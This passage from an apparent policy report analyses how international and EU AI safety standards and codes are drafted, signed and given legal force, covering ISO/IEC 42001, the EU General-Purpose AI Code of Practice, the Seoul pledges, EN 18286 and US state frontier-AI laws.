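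The duties still have some value because a developer with no procedure has to create one, and once its risk criteria are in writing, an auditor can check whether it followed them. But certification may change little for a company that already has a detailed safety framework. In the terms Downs and colleagues use for treaties, the standard would have little depth for that company, though it could have a great deal for a small firm that had never assessed its risks.

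It is difficult to find out whether stricter clauses were removed during drafting. ISO requires a user account for access to SC 42's working documents, and Roberts and Ziosi found that many standards bodies publish little about who proposed a text or helped to write it. The Basel Committee negotiates in secret but publishes drafts, so readers can see which requirements became weaker. Outsiders usually have only the final text of an SC 42 standard, which makes it hard to test the prediction that objections increase when a government plans to use a standard in law.

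### Evidence of use

Roberts and Ziosi name the AI developer Anthropic and the Indian technology company Infosys among the early users of ISO/IEC 42001, but describe such use as exceptional. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) also calls adoption of formal AI standards the exception. Both attribute this to competition from faster industry frameworks. Their wording is so similar that they may share a source, so the ITU report should not count as independent confirmation.

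A certificate is better evidence than a vote because it requires an outside audit, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only how an organisation manages AI within a defined scope. A customer therefore needs to know which products and offices are in that scope before drawing conclusions about a particular model. Counts of identical national editions are weaker evidence, since a national body can republish a standard without any company using it.

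Canayaz and Wang tried to measure the effect of AI standards on companies' investment. They collected 5,456 standards published between 1972 and 2023 by the committees on their list. More than half came from two committees, one on industrial data (1,771) and one on coding pictures and sound (1,168). Many of these two committees' standards have little to do with AI as most people understand it.

A growing industry may produce both more standards and more investment, so comparing the two directly would be misleading. Canayaz and Wang therefore used changes in the membership of the UN Security Council, where most seats rotate between countries every two years. Earlier research had found that countries receive more aid while they hold a seat, perhaps in return for their support. Canayaz and Wang argue that the rotation also changes how sympathetic members of standards committees are to the Council's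 permanent members, and so how many standards pass in committees that the permanent members run. The method works only if the rotation affects companies' investment solely through the standards.

One paper found that more standards led to more investment, with larger gains for companies from the countries that ran the committees. But Veldkamp (2024), an economist who discussed the paper at a conference, pointed out that the effects look small, since doubling the number of standards raises capital spending by 0.5 percent and research spending by 1.65 percent. Veldkamp also asked whether companies had merely postponed investment while the committees were writing the standards, and whether the leading countries' gains came at the expense of others.

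Standards on machine learning and data exchange were associated with higher investment, while those on privacy were associated with much lower research spending. If this result holds up, companies have a financial reason to support technical standards and resist those that restrict what they can do. But the paper is an early draft, and higher investment doesn't show that companies adopted the standards. A company may spend more on AI after a standard appears because the market looks more settled, even if it doesn't follow the standard.

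### Compromise or immature measurement?

The lack of numerical limits could result from political compromise. Countries disagree about fairness, and companies don't want limits that their products might fail, but almost everyone can agree that a developer should have a procedure. One interviewee told Roberts and Ziosi that standards bodies tend to focus on what counts as a "proper procedure" and avoid the underlying ethical question. If this political explanation is right, better tests would not produce stricter standards, because participants would still disagree about the pass mark.

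The other explanation is that nobody yet knows how to measure the risks well enough. Researchers have studied bias for years in systems that classify people, such as those that choose which applicants to interview. But a language model produces text for millions of purposes, and its developer updates it often. A limit based on a poor test could reward developers for training their models to pass that test. MLCommons was also helping to draft another part of the testing series, 42119-8, on what makes a benchmark useful, and a committee still working on that question has good reason not to require a particular score.

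The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. It assessed how prepared 24 countries were for frontier AI and found most of them weaker in technical evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions. But a country may lack evaluators because it hasn't paid for them, so the finding does not show that the science is inadequate.

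Older kinds of AI are easier to measure, so they offer a partial test of whether immature measurement makes standards vague. ISO/IEC TS 12791 describes statistical measures of bias and ways to reduce it, so better science seems to lead to more specific standards. But as the four-fifths example shows, two countries can calculate the same selection rates and still disagree about which difference is unlawful. Immature measurement therefore probably explains much of the vagueness about how to test language models. Even with good tests, legal and political disagreement would make it hard to set a pass mark.

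The format of 42001 is a simpler explanation for some of its content. ISO and IEC require management system standards to share a common structure, whether they concern quality, information security or AI. When members approved a project for a management system, they chose a text about procedures. The absence of numerical limits from 42001 may therefore not be evidence of a fight over them, and an outsider looking for such evidence may need to consult a different document.

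The testing series is a better place to look because a pass mark could reasonably appear there. After each enquiry vote, SC 42's secretariat must send national bodies a report with every comment and its response. If ISO and IEC published these reports, outsiders could see whether anyone proposed a limit and whether objections were about the quality of the test or how high the limit was set. The United States Studies Centre recommends publishing more data on votes and proposals. Publication would not require any country to adopt a standard, although participants might become more guarded in what they write.

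## Frontier AI codes and pledges: who helped write them and who signed

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is easier to study than SC 42's standards, because its authors published their drafts and the European Commission publishes the names of the companies that signed. Other texts on frontier AI require less of companies. They include the pledges developers made at a summit in Seoul, a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies, and guidance from a network of government AI institutes.

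| Text | Who wrote or issued it | How a company commits | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code (July 2025) | Independent experts chosen by the Commission | Signs all or part of it | Companies report to the EU's AI Office |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | The British and South Korean governments, with companies | Agrees to the pledges | Companies publish their own safety frameworks |
| G7 Hiroshima code (October 2023) | G7 governments | There is nothing to sign | Companies may file reports, which the OECD publishes |
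| Institutes' network guidance (July 2026) | Government institutes | There is nothing to sign | Institutes meet and run joint tests |

### How the EU code was drafted

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because the Act treats those models as posing "systemic risk". The code of practice describes one way to meet these duties. Companies can choose not to sign it, but they must then show by other means that they comply.

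The Commission's AI Office chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests. Nine of them wrote the safety chapter, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Marta Ziosi, who co-wrote the interview study of AI standards experts described earlier. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025).

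Companies could object to a clause, but the chairs decided whether to keep it. A company that disliked the final text could refuse to sign it but could not block it. In the earlier example of five participants with different limits on stringency, independent drafters could set the stringency at 5 and lose two signatures, whereas a consensus committee that expected the text to become mandatory would stop at 3. The chairs still had a reason for restraint, because a code that no leading developer signed would have been of little use to the Commission.

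Companies had other ways to make their case besides surveys. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, cite a finding by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had privileged access to Commission meetings and its own workshops. They add that experts in the working groups complained of a lack of transparency from around the time of the third draft. It is therefore easier to tell from the published drafts what changed than who secured each change.

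### Three safety clauses from draft to final text

| Subject | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final text (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Required for some risks, for example if the company cannot show that its model adds no new risk | Required unless the model is sufficiently safe | Required unless the model is similar to a safe one or the company cannot find qualified testers |
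| Whistleblowers | A separate commitment, with reporting channels and deadlines | A shorter commitment not to retaliate | One of seven examples of a healthy risk culture |
| Risks to assess | A main list and "additional risks for consideration" | A main list and a renamed optional list | Four risks for every company, plus any others it finds to be systemic |

The record is fullest for outside testing, because Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains its changes in boxes. Providers had argued that few qualified testers existed, that outside testing could be unnecessary and onerous, and that the rule might become a system of government approval. Other participants wanted mandatory testing. The chairs specified when a provider needed outside testers and made clear that the provider could disagree with the testers' recommendations.

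The third draft made outside testing the default. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, welcomed this because companies would find it harder to exempt themselves. Some industry bodies still called the assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

The final safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), still requires outside testing, with two exceptions. One lets a company skip this testing for a particular risk if its new model resembles a "safe reference model". The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and have no known differences that would materially raise it. A model that was on the market before the chapter came out can serve as the reference if the company knows enough about it and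 has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The other exception applies when a company looks early for qualified testers, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Torchio and Goodger expect outside testing to become normal for new models anyway, because companies want each release to differ from the last.

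Whistleblower protection became weaker with each draft. The second draft required companies with more than 50 employees to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Much of this repeated an existing EU directive, which various stakeholders had asked the chairs to restate. In the third draft, companies still promised not to retaliate against workers who gave the authorities information about systemic risks. In the final text, companies commit only to promoting a "healthy risk culture", and non-retaliation is one example of what that might include.

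Torchio and Goodger describe this as removing the protection. The directive still covers people who report infringements of the AI Act, so the workers who lose protection are mainly those who report a serious risk that breaks no rule. Company pressure could explain the change, but so could a wish to avoid duplicating the law. The final chapter has no box explaining the change.

The list of risks also became shorter. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the first draft's examples included large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. Every signatory to the final text must assess four risks:

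- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

Under the final version, a company must assess discrimination in depth only if its own analysis finds that risk to be systemic. Torchio and Goodger, who welcome the end of the two-tier list, are therefore too generous when they say the final version does not distinguish between systemic risks. The drafters did have a legal reason to treat discrimination differently, because the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a simple model can discriminate too.

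### Company objections and missing numbers

The clearest evidence that companies changed the text is in the rules for the safety report a developer must send the AI Office for each model. Developers feared that sending it before release would look like asking for permission, so the chairs stated in the second draft that it was due at release. The final text allows a developer up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. Torchio and Goodger object that regulators could learn about a danger too late to prevent it.

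The second draft also contained numerical performance indicators, which the chairs dropped from the third. Under one, companies would have repeated all evaluations relevant to the highest level of risk every six months. Others were easy to meet. For example, a company could satisfy one by describing safeguards for every level of risk or by stating that no safeguards existed yet. Dropping the indicators therefore did not always make the code less strict.

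The final text sets deadlines for reporting incidents but no limit on acceptable risk. A company must make an initial report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within ten days if someone died. But the company writes its own criteria for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, as it would under ISO/IEC 42001. The code goes further than that standard by requiring outside testers and reports to a regulator.

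These drafts cannot be used to test the prediction that objections increase once a government announces it will use a text in law. The code was tied to the AI Act from the start, so there is no earlier period for comparison.

### Who signed the EU code, and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, were among the first to sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI. By September 2026, the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the full code, and the Commission does not explain the fall.

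Even the count of 21 signatories overstates support for the safety rules. The safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, which means many signatories took on no safety duties by signing. The list includes Anthropic and France's Mistral AI but no leading Chinese developer. A company's absence from the list is weaker evidence of opposition than a public refusal, because the company may not have considered signing.

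Meta publicly refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The chairs had already answered a version of this objection in the second draft, saying that their rule on outside testing followed Recital 114, an explanatory passage in the Act. The recital mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. This supports the chairs' view that outside testing is within the Act's scope, but it also supports Meta's objection because it presents internal testing as an alternative.

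Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter. It said that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules were an overreach. According to the European Commission, xAI must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta could also have signed the safety chapter alone but did not, which suggests that it objected to more than the copyright rules.

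Companies had reasons to sign that had little to do with safety. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less regulatory scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That overstates the pressure, since Meta did not sign, but companies that refused still had obligations.

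Signing also gave companies influence over how the code works in practice. Signatories set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which first met on 30 January 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*, reported that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had joined and that the group would coordinate on guidance, technical developments and research. The taskforce is for signatories, whereas companies could comment on drafts of the code without promising anything.

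### The Seoul pledges and the Hiroshima reports

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The first 16 included Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

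Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, and in 2025 METR, which evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies that had. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is keeping its promise to hold back a dangerous model, because the company sets the limit itself and usually runs the tests that show whether a model has reached it.

Meta accepted the Seoul pledges but not the EU code. This fits the theory that a participant accepts strict wording more readily when it doesn't expect others to enforce it. But the EU code is also much longer and covers copyright, which the Seoul pledges do not, so the comparison supports the theory only weakly.

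The G7 governments wrote the Hiroshima code of conduct, which lists 11 actions, such as testing models before and after release. In February 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a voluntary questionnaire for companies about how they apply the code. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. They write the answers themselves, but an answer that names a particular test gives outsiders something to check.

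### Scoring whether companies kept their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored what 16 companies had publicly disclosed against a detailed rubric based on eight pledges that companies had made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

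A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, since it could protect its weights well and keep the details secret. But the low scores mean the public had little basis for believing those companies. The study covers pledges other than the Seoul ones, and its results date from 2025, before the newest models.

The EU code should give regulators, though not necessarily the public, better evidence than this. The AI Office receives the companies' safety reports unredacted, unless national security law requires redactions. Companies publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information from these summaries.

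### How much each kind of evidence reveals

We may learn less from a developer's signature than from its refusal to sign. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all developers would test their models properly without any code. Because regulators treat signatories more leniently, 90 percent of these careful developers sign, but so do 80 percent of the others. Suppose also that 80 percent of careful developers publish a full report from an outside tester, compared with 10 percent of the rest.

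| What an observer sees | Chance that the developer is careful |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 percent |
| It signed | 53 percent |
| It refused to sign | 33 percent |
| It published an outside tester's report | 89 percent |

The signature barely changes the estimate because careful and careless developers both benefit from signing. A refusal changes it more in this example, but would not change it at all if both kinds of developer were equally likely to object to the copyright rules. A company's stated reasons for refusing therefore matter, although it is unlikely to say that it refused because its testing is poor.

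xAI's partial signature is more informative about its preferences than a full one would have been, for the same reason that a seller's choice between two goods can be more believable than praise for both. It suggests that xAI found the safety duties easier to accept than the copyright ones. It does not show that xAI's models are safer than Meta's.

The deleted whistleblower clause shows that the drafters once thought a firm promise was appropriate and later accepted a weaker one, but the drafts don't show which companies would have kept that promise. The history of outside testing is more useful because providers opposed the requirement and many signed anyway. But the boxes in the second draft refer only to "providers", so an observer cannot identify a company that objected and later signed.

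### The government institutes' network

The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes work for governments, and the network's texts place no duties on companies. Institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched it in San Francisco in November 2024, according to its *Mission Statement* (2024). The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

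After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The British government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name omits the word "safety", but this alone is weak evidence that members care less about safety, since evaluation was already a large part of their work.

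In February 2026, the network published a list of evaluation practices its members agreed on and a list of questions they had not settled. The second list helps outsiders understand why a practice is missing from the first.

The network completed its first full guidance document, on automated tests of language models, for third-party evaluators in July 2026. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a member of the network, describes the document's advice on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, keeping logs and drawing out a model's full abilities.

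This guidance could matter for the EU code, which requires outside testing but leaves many details to the testers. The code also directs companies to consider risk information from bodies such as the network, if the AI Office endorses those bodies for that purpose. Institutes outside the EU could therefore influence what European regulators expect, even though their own governments have not adopted the code.

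Members have also run tests together. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes an exercise that tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and the department lists every network member except the United States as a participant. Taking part in a test uses staff time, so it is better evidence of a member's interest than having its name on a document. But the United States may have been absent for an ordinary reason, such as a shortage of staff.

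### Calls for global standards in 2026

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI called on the US government to work with other countries on global technical standards for frontier AI. ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026), which summarizes a Gizmodo article, says the proposal includes standards for AI that improves itself. OpenAI wants the government to use existing bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American member of the institutes' network. The call does not commit OpenAI to following the resulting standards, but it is notable because experts interviewed by Roberts and Ziosi had described the company as largely absent from international standards work.

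Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, give a more openly competitive reason to take part. They argue that countries that set standards help their own companies in foreign markets, and that the United States should shape international AI frameworks instead of leaving them to China. They also think China gains diplomatic prestige even if its participation is more performative than substantive. Both want the United States to compete with China, so their account is not neutral evidence of Chinese motives, but they state the prestige motive unusually clearly.

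Talks between the US and Chinese governments have given outsiders even less to check. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Thorbecke 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Without a shared text, outsiders cannot tell whether the two sides meant the same thing.

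Britain plans to seek a written agreement, the Manchester Compact, during its G20 presidency in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain would then help write the compact before deciding what to require of companies at home. Other governments could reasonably ask for a draft British law, or at least a date for one, before treating Britain's proposal as a commitment.

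## How optional AI safety standards can become required

Britain's Manchester Compact is a proposal with no law behind it. In the European Union, the European Commission has asked standards bodies to write documents that show companies how to comply with the AI Act, which is already law. California, New York and Illinois instead require frontier developers to publish their own safety frameworks. Under either approach, a standard can gain legal force while remaining formally voluntary.

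### How a European standard earns a legal presumption

A company that follows a harmonised standard can gain a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume it meets the legal duties the standard covers unless they have evidence otherwise. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then show by other means that it meets those duties.

The first standard published in support of the AI Act was EN 18286, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It sets out a quality management system, meaning the procedures a company uses to keep its AI systems within the law. It became a harmonised standard in five steps:

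1. The Commission requested the work. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a page from an online standards shop, lists two requests behind EN 18286.
2. A committee wrote a draft. CEN and CENELEC are Europe's counterparts to ISO and IEC, and a working group of their joint AI committee, JTC 21, did the drafting.
3. National standards bodies circulated the draft for comment. The German body, DIN (2026), issued its edition in March 2026 at prices from €149.80.
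4. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a website that tracks technology rules.
5. The Commission published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

A standard provides a presumption of conformity only after the last step, when the Commission publishes the standard's reference. The Commission can withhold the reference if the standard does not satisfy the law. BSI, the British standards body, announced on 23 July that EN 18286 provided the presumption, nearly twelve weeks too early, in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026).

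The presumption also covers only the requirements that the standard covers. Smith's blog post about the draft, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, links it to Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. A company could follow EN 18286 perfectly and still break the Act's separate rules on accuracy or data.

### Who writes European AI standards

JTC 21's experts come mainly from national committees. An American or Chinese company usually takes part through a European subsidiary that joins one of these committees, such as the DIN committee responsible for EN 18286. The subsidiary's employee can then help write the text. But since 2022, EU law has allowed only national bodies from EU countries and their close partners to make the final decisions on standards that the Commission requests. BSI can publish EN 18286 as a British standard but has no deciding vote on it.

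The European consumer group ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). This shows that consumer experts had access, but not whether they changed any clauses, which outsiders may find hard to check. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in the drafting.

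Companies cannot assume that a text they helped write at ISO will have legal effect in Europe. Smith reports that in May 2024 the EU's AI Office found that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, did not fully align with the AI Act. European standard-setters wrote EN 18286 instead. One likely reason is that 42001 lets an organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk, whereas the Act protects people outside the organisation. If another WTO member challenged the EU's departure from the international standard, the EU could argue that 42001 was inappropriate for protecting those people.

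### Late standards and a postponed law

The EU AI Act's duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the supporting standards were late.

| Part of the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
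| Quality management standard, EN 18286 | Presumption available since 14 October 2026 |
| Duties on high-risk uses listed in the Act | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products | Apply from 2 August 2028 |

EN 18286 helps companies show they meet a duty that will not apply for another year. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that European Parliament researchers updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

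The postponement creates a bad incentive, because a company that would prefer no rule benefits when a slow committee delays the law. There is no evidence that anyone stalled JTC 21 for this reason. The late creation of national authorities also contributed to the postponement, according to the regulation, and the committee was working on a new and difficult subject.

The Act lets the Commission reduce this incentive. If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Commission can write "common specifications" that carry the same presumption. A participant that blocks a standard may then end up with a text written by officials, over which it has less influence.

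A standard written for one law can also gain force under another. The July regulation lets makers of AI-enabled machinery use AI Act standards to gain a presumption of conformity with a separate machinery law until that law has its own AI standards. A participant that considered only the AI Act would have underestimated how widely those standards might apply.

### What signing the EU code changes

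The duties on general-purpose models became enforceable in August, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. For now, a frontier developer can use the Code of Practice to show that it meets these duties, which EN 18286 was not written to cover.

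The code carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard. According to the July regulation, such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not give a presumption of conformity. Developers can still rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate. Signing therefore changes how a developer demonstrates compliance, but not whether the Act applies to it.

The July regulation also removed a power that might have made the code stronger. The original Act allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. Lawmakers considered this power unnecessary.

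Even so, officials are beginning to treat the code somewhat like a law. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) studies Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risks. It interprets the commitment as lawyers interpret statutes, by looking at the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and their purpose. It then provides a checklist for assigning four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and checking that the arrangements work. The study is not binding, but a signatory that ignores it may have to explain why to the AI Office. The study gives less attention to the measure on risk culture, which contains the weakened whistleblower clause.

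### State laws that require a description

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". It does not require them to follow any particular standard. A developer could write that it had reviewed ISO/IEC 42001 and used parts of it, without seeking a certificate.

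The description can still create an obligation, because SB 53 also requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes. If a developer promises to test its models under a named standard, California's attorney general can enforce that promise by seeking penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise the developer to mention many standards without promising to follow any.

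New York revised its RAISE Act to follow California's model, and Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315. Both take effect at the start of 2027 (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), identifies SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If auditors check developers only against their own frameworks, a developer with a vague framework will pass easily. Auditors who want to compare developers may turn to published test methods, which would give those methods more influence than the legislature gave them.

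Colorado's 2024 AI law contained a stronger reference to standards. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) explains that the law required companies to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. As enacted, it named ISO/IEC 42001 and the US government's AI Risk Management Framework. A company that found and fixed a violation could use its compliance with such a framework as part of a legal defence. This rewarded companies for following a standard, while SB 53 rewards them only for describing what they do. By late 2025, Colorado was working on changes to the law.

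### The trade-off between force and participation

When companies expect a standard to become law, they take it more seriously, but reluctant companies also have more reason to weaken it or leave the committee.

In the earlier example of five participants, a standard that was certain to become compulsory could require only 3 on a ten-point scale, but it would change the behaviour of the least careful participant. A standard with a one-in-five chance of becoming compulsory could require 7, but it might change nobody's behaviour if only participants who already met it adopted it. A weak compulsory standard is therefore more useful when most of the danger comes from the least careful developer. Neither standard is enough if even careful developers need to do more than they would choose to.

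Europe's presumption of conformity softens the trade-off, because a company that dislikes the standard can prove compliance in another way. Suppose that a participant with a ceiling of 2 would lose 3 by using this alternative and 1 by blocking the text. If the chance that the standard becomes required is 0.3, the participant would accept a standard no stricter than about 5.3 without the alternative. With it, the expected loss from accepting any standard is at most 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, which is less than the loss from blocking, so the participant has no reason to block even the strictest text. If the standard is certain to become required, the loss from accepting it could reach 3, and the participant would again resist anything stricter than 3.

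If companies can use their own methods instead of following the standard, those methods have to be demanding too, or companies will use them to avoid the standard's requirements. The regulator therefore needs enough expertise to judge each company's method, which is harder than checking every company against the same document.

The risk that participants leave is especially serious for frontier AI because so few companies develop the most capable models. A committee that loses one of these companies may lose the company's knowledge of the latest systems and the best chance of changing how it behaves. But a law can still apply to a company that has left the committee. For example, Meta refused to sign the EU code but still has to comply with the AI Act.

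### The argument for keeping standards voluntary

Mueller and Yoo think governments should mostly leave AI standards voluntary. They argue that private standards, even if they are not ideal, work better than the regulation governments can realistically produce. Users can abandon a bad voluntary standard, but companies must follow a bad compulsory one until officials correct it. They point to Wi-Fi, which became the usual way to connect devices to a local network even though many people had expected Bluetooth to fill that role.

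The Wi-Fi example is better evidence about compatibility standards than about safety standards. People can tell which wireless connection is faster, but customers cannot easily tell whether a developer properly tested its chatbot's ability to help with biological weapons, and many of the people at risk would not be customers.

Mueller and Yoo recognise that some standards would cost companies money without any immediate benefit, and that companies might move to more lenient forums. Their main answer is that companies will adopt serious standards to avoid regulation. They cite Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, who found that American companies reduced toxic releases more when the threat of regulation was greater. But the public could see data on those releases. Much of what happens inside an AI company is harder to observe, so the company may be able to satisfy politicians with a standard that changes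 little.

Under this answer, the case for voluntary standards also depends on the government's willingness to regulate. Companies need to believe that a weak standard will lead to a law, so the trade-off between force and participation remains. Mueller and Yoo accept that the threat of regulation must be credible, and want governments to keep monitoring the industry.

They also expect a public backlash against companies that choose a lenient forum over a more demanding and representative one. That could discipline a well-known company, but only if journalists or customers understand the difference between the forums. Courts might also apply pressure by treating compliance with a standard as evidence of reasonable care. Mueller and Yoo offer this as a general principle of negligence law, not as a ruling in an AI case.

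*Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) argues that standards are important but cannot replace law. It proposes that laws define acceptable behaviour and standards specify how companies demonstrate it. Its model is the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components. A US executive order and government purchasing rules made this list a practical requirement for suppliers without the need for a treaty.

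### Borrowing obligations from cars, banks and aviation

A duty to adopt a standard or explain why not would be a modest first step. The 1998 vehicle agreement includes a version of this duty, which works because the voters are governments with their own rule-making procedures. In ISO's AI committee, the voters are standards bodies, many of which have no power over domestic law, so governments would have to accept the duty separately or place it on developers. There are few enough frontier AI developers that a regulator could read every explanation. But a company could truthfully say that it had adopted ISO/IEC 42001 and still set its own limits on risk. The slow American response to the pedestrian-safety rules suggests that the duty also needs a deadline.

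Published peer review depends even more on precise standards. Basel's reviewers can compare a country's banking rules with a detailed minimum standard, and publicity has helped persuade some members to fix technical gaps. The government AI institutes have the expertise to review one another's work, but they have no comparable standard to review it against. They would also need access to confidential safety reports. The EU's AI Office receives these reports, but most other institutes have no general right to see them. A review that takes several years, as Basel's can, would describe AI models that companies had already replaced.

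Mutual recognition of AI approvals is further away. Under the 1958 vehicle agreement, countries accept one another's approvals because they share test methods and trust the authorities that apply them. Most countries do not approve frontier models before release, so they have no approvals for others to recognise. Developers also update their models often, so an approval could be out of date within weeks. Countries could begin by accepting one another's test results while making their own decisions about release. The institutes' joint exercises are a step towards this, but a country would still need to check that developers were not choosing the most lenient tester.

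*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a stronger system, in which a new international organisation would certify countries, not companies, according to how well they oversee AI. Certified countries would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also deny those countries specialised chips.

Civil aviation is one precedent. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries oversee airline safety, and the United States restricts new services by airlines from countries that fall short of its standards. This works because those airlines want access to American airports. Advanced chips could provide similar leverage over a country that cannot make its own. An import ban would be much harder to enforce, since a finished product rarely shows whether AI helped design it.

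The main difficulty is applying the system to the United States and China. A large market can put pressure on a smaller country in aviation, but the most important frontier AI developers are in the two countries that others would find hardest to exclude. The proposal also depends on prior agreement about minimum standards, because it could make an agreed standard more effective but cannot settle what that standard should require.

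### Standards led by AI safety institutes

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers which countries' institutes should work together. It compares three models by how quickly they could respond to new technology, how legitimate other countries would find them, and how much expertise they would have.

| Participants | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
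|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, mostly rich democracies | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The wide membership of ISO and IEC's AI committee, SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

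The first model has made the most progress, through the institutes' international network. But the network's July 2026 guidance covers only how to run automated tests, which is much less than the common safety thresholds described in the paper.

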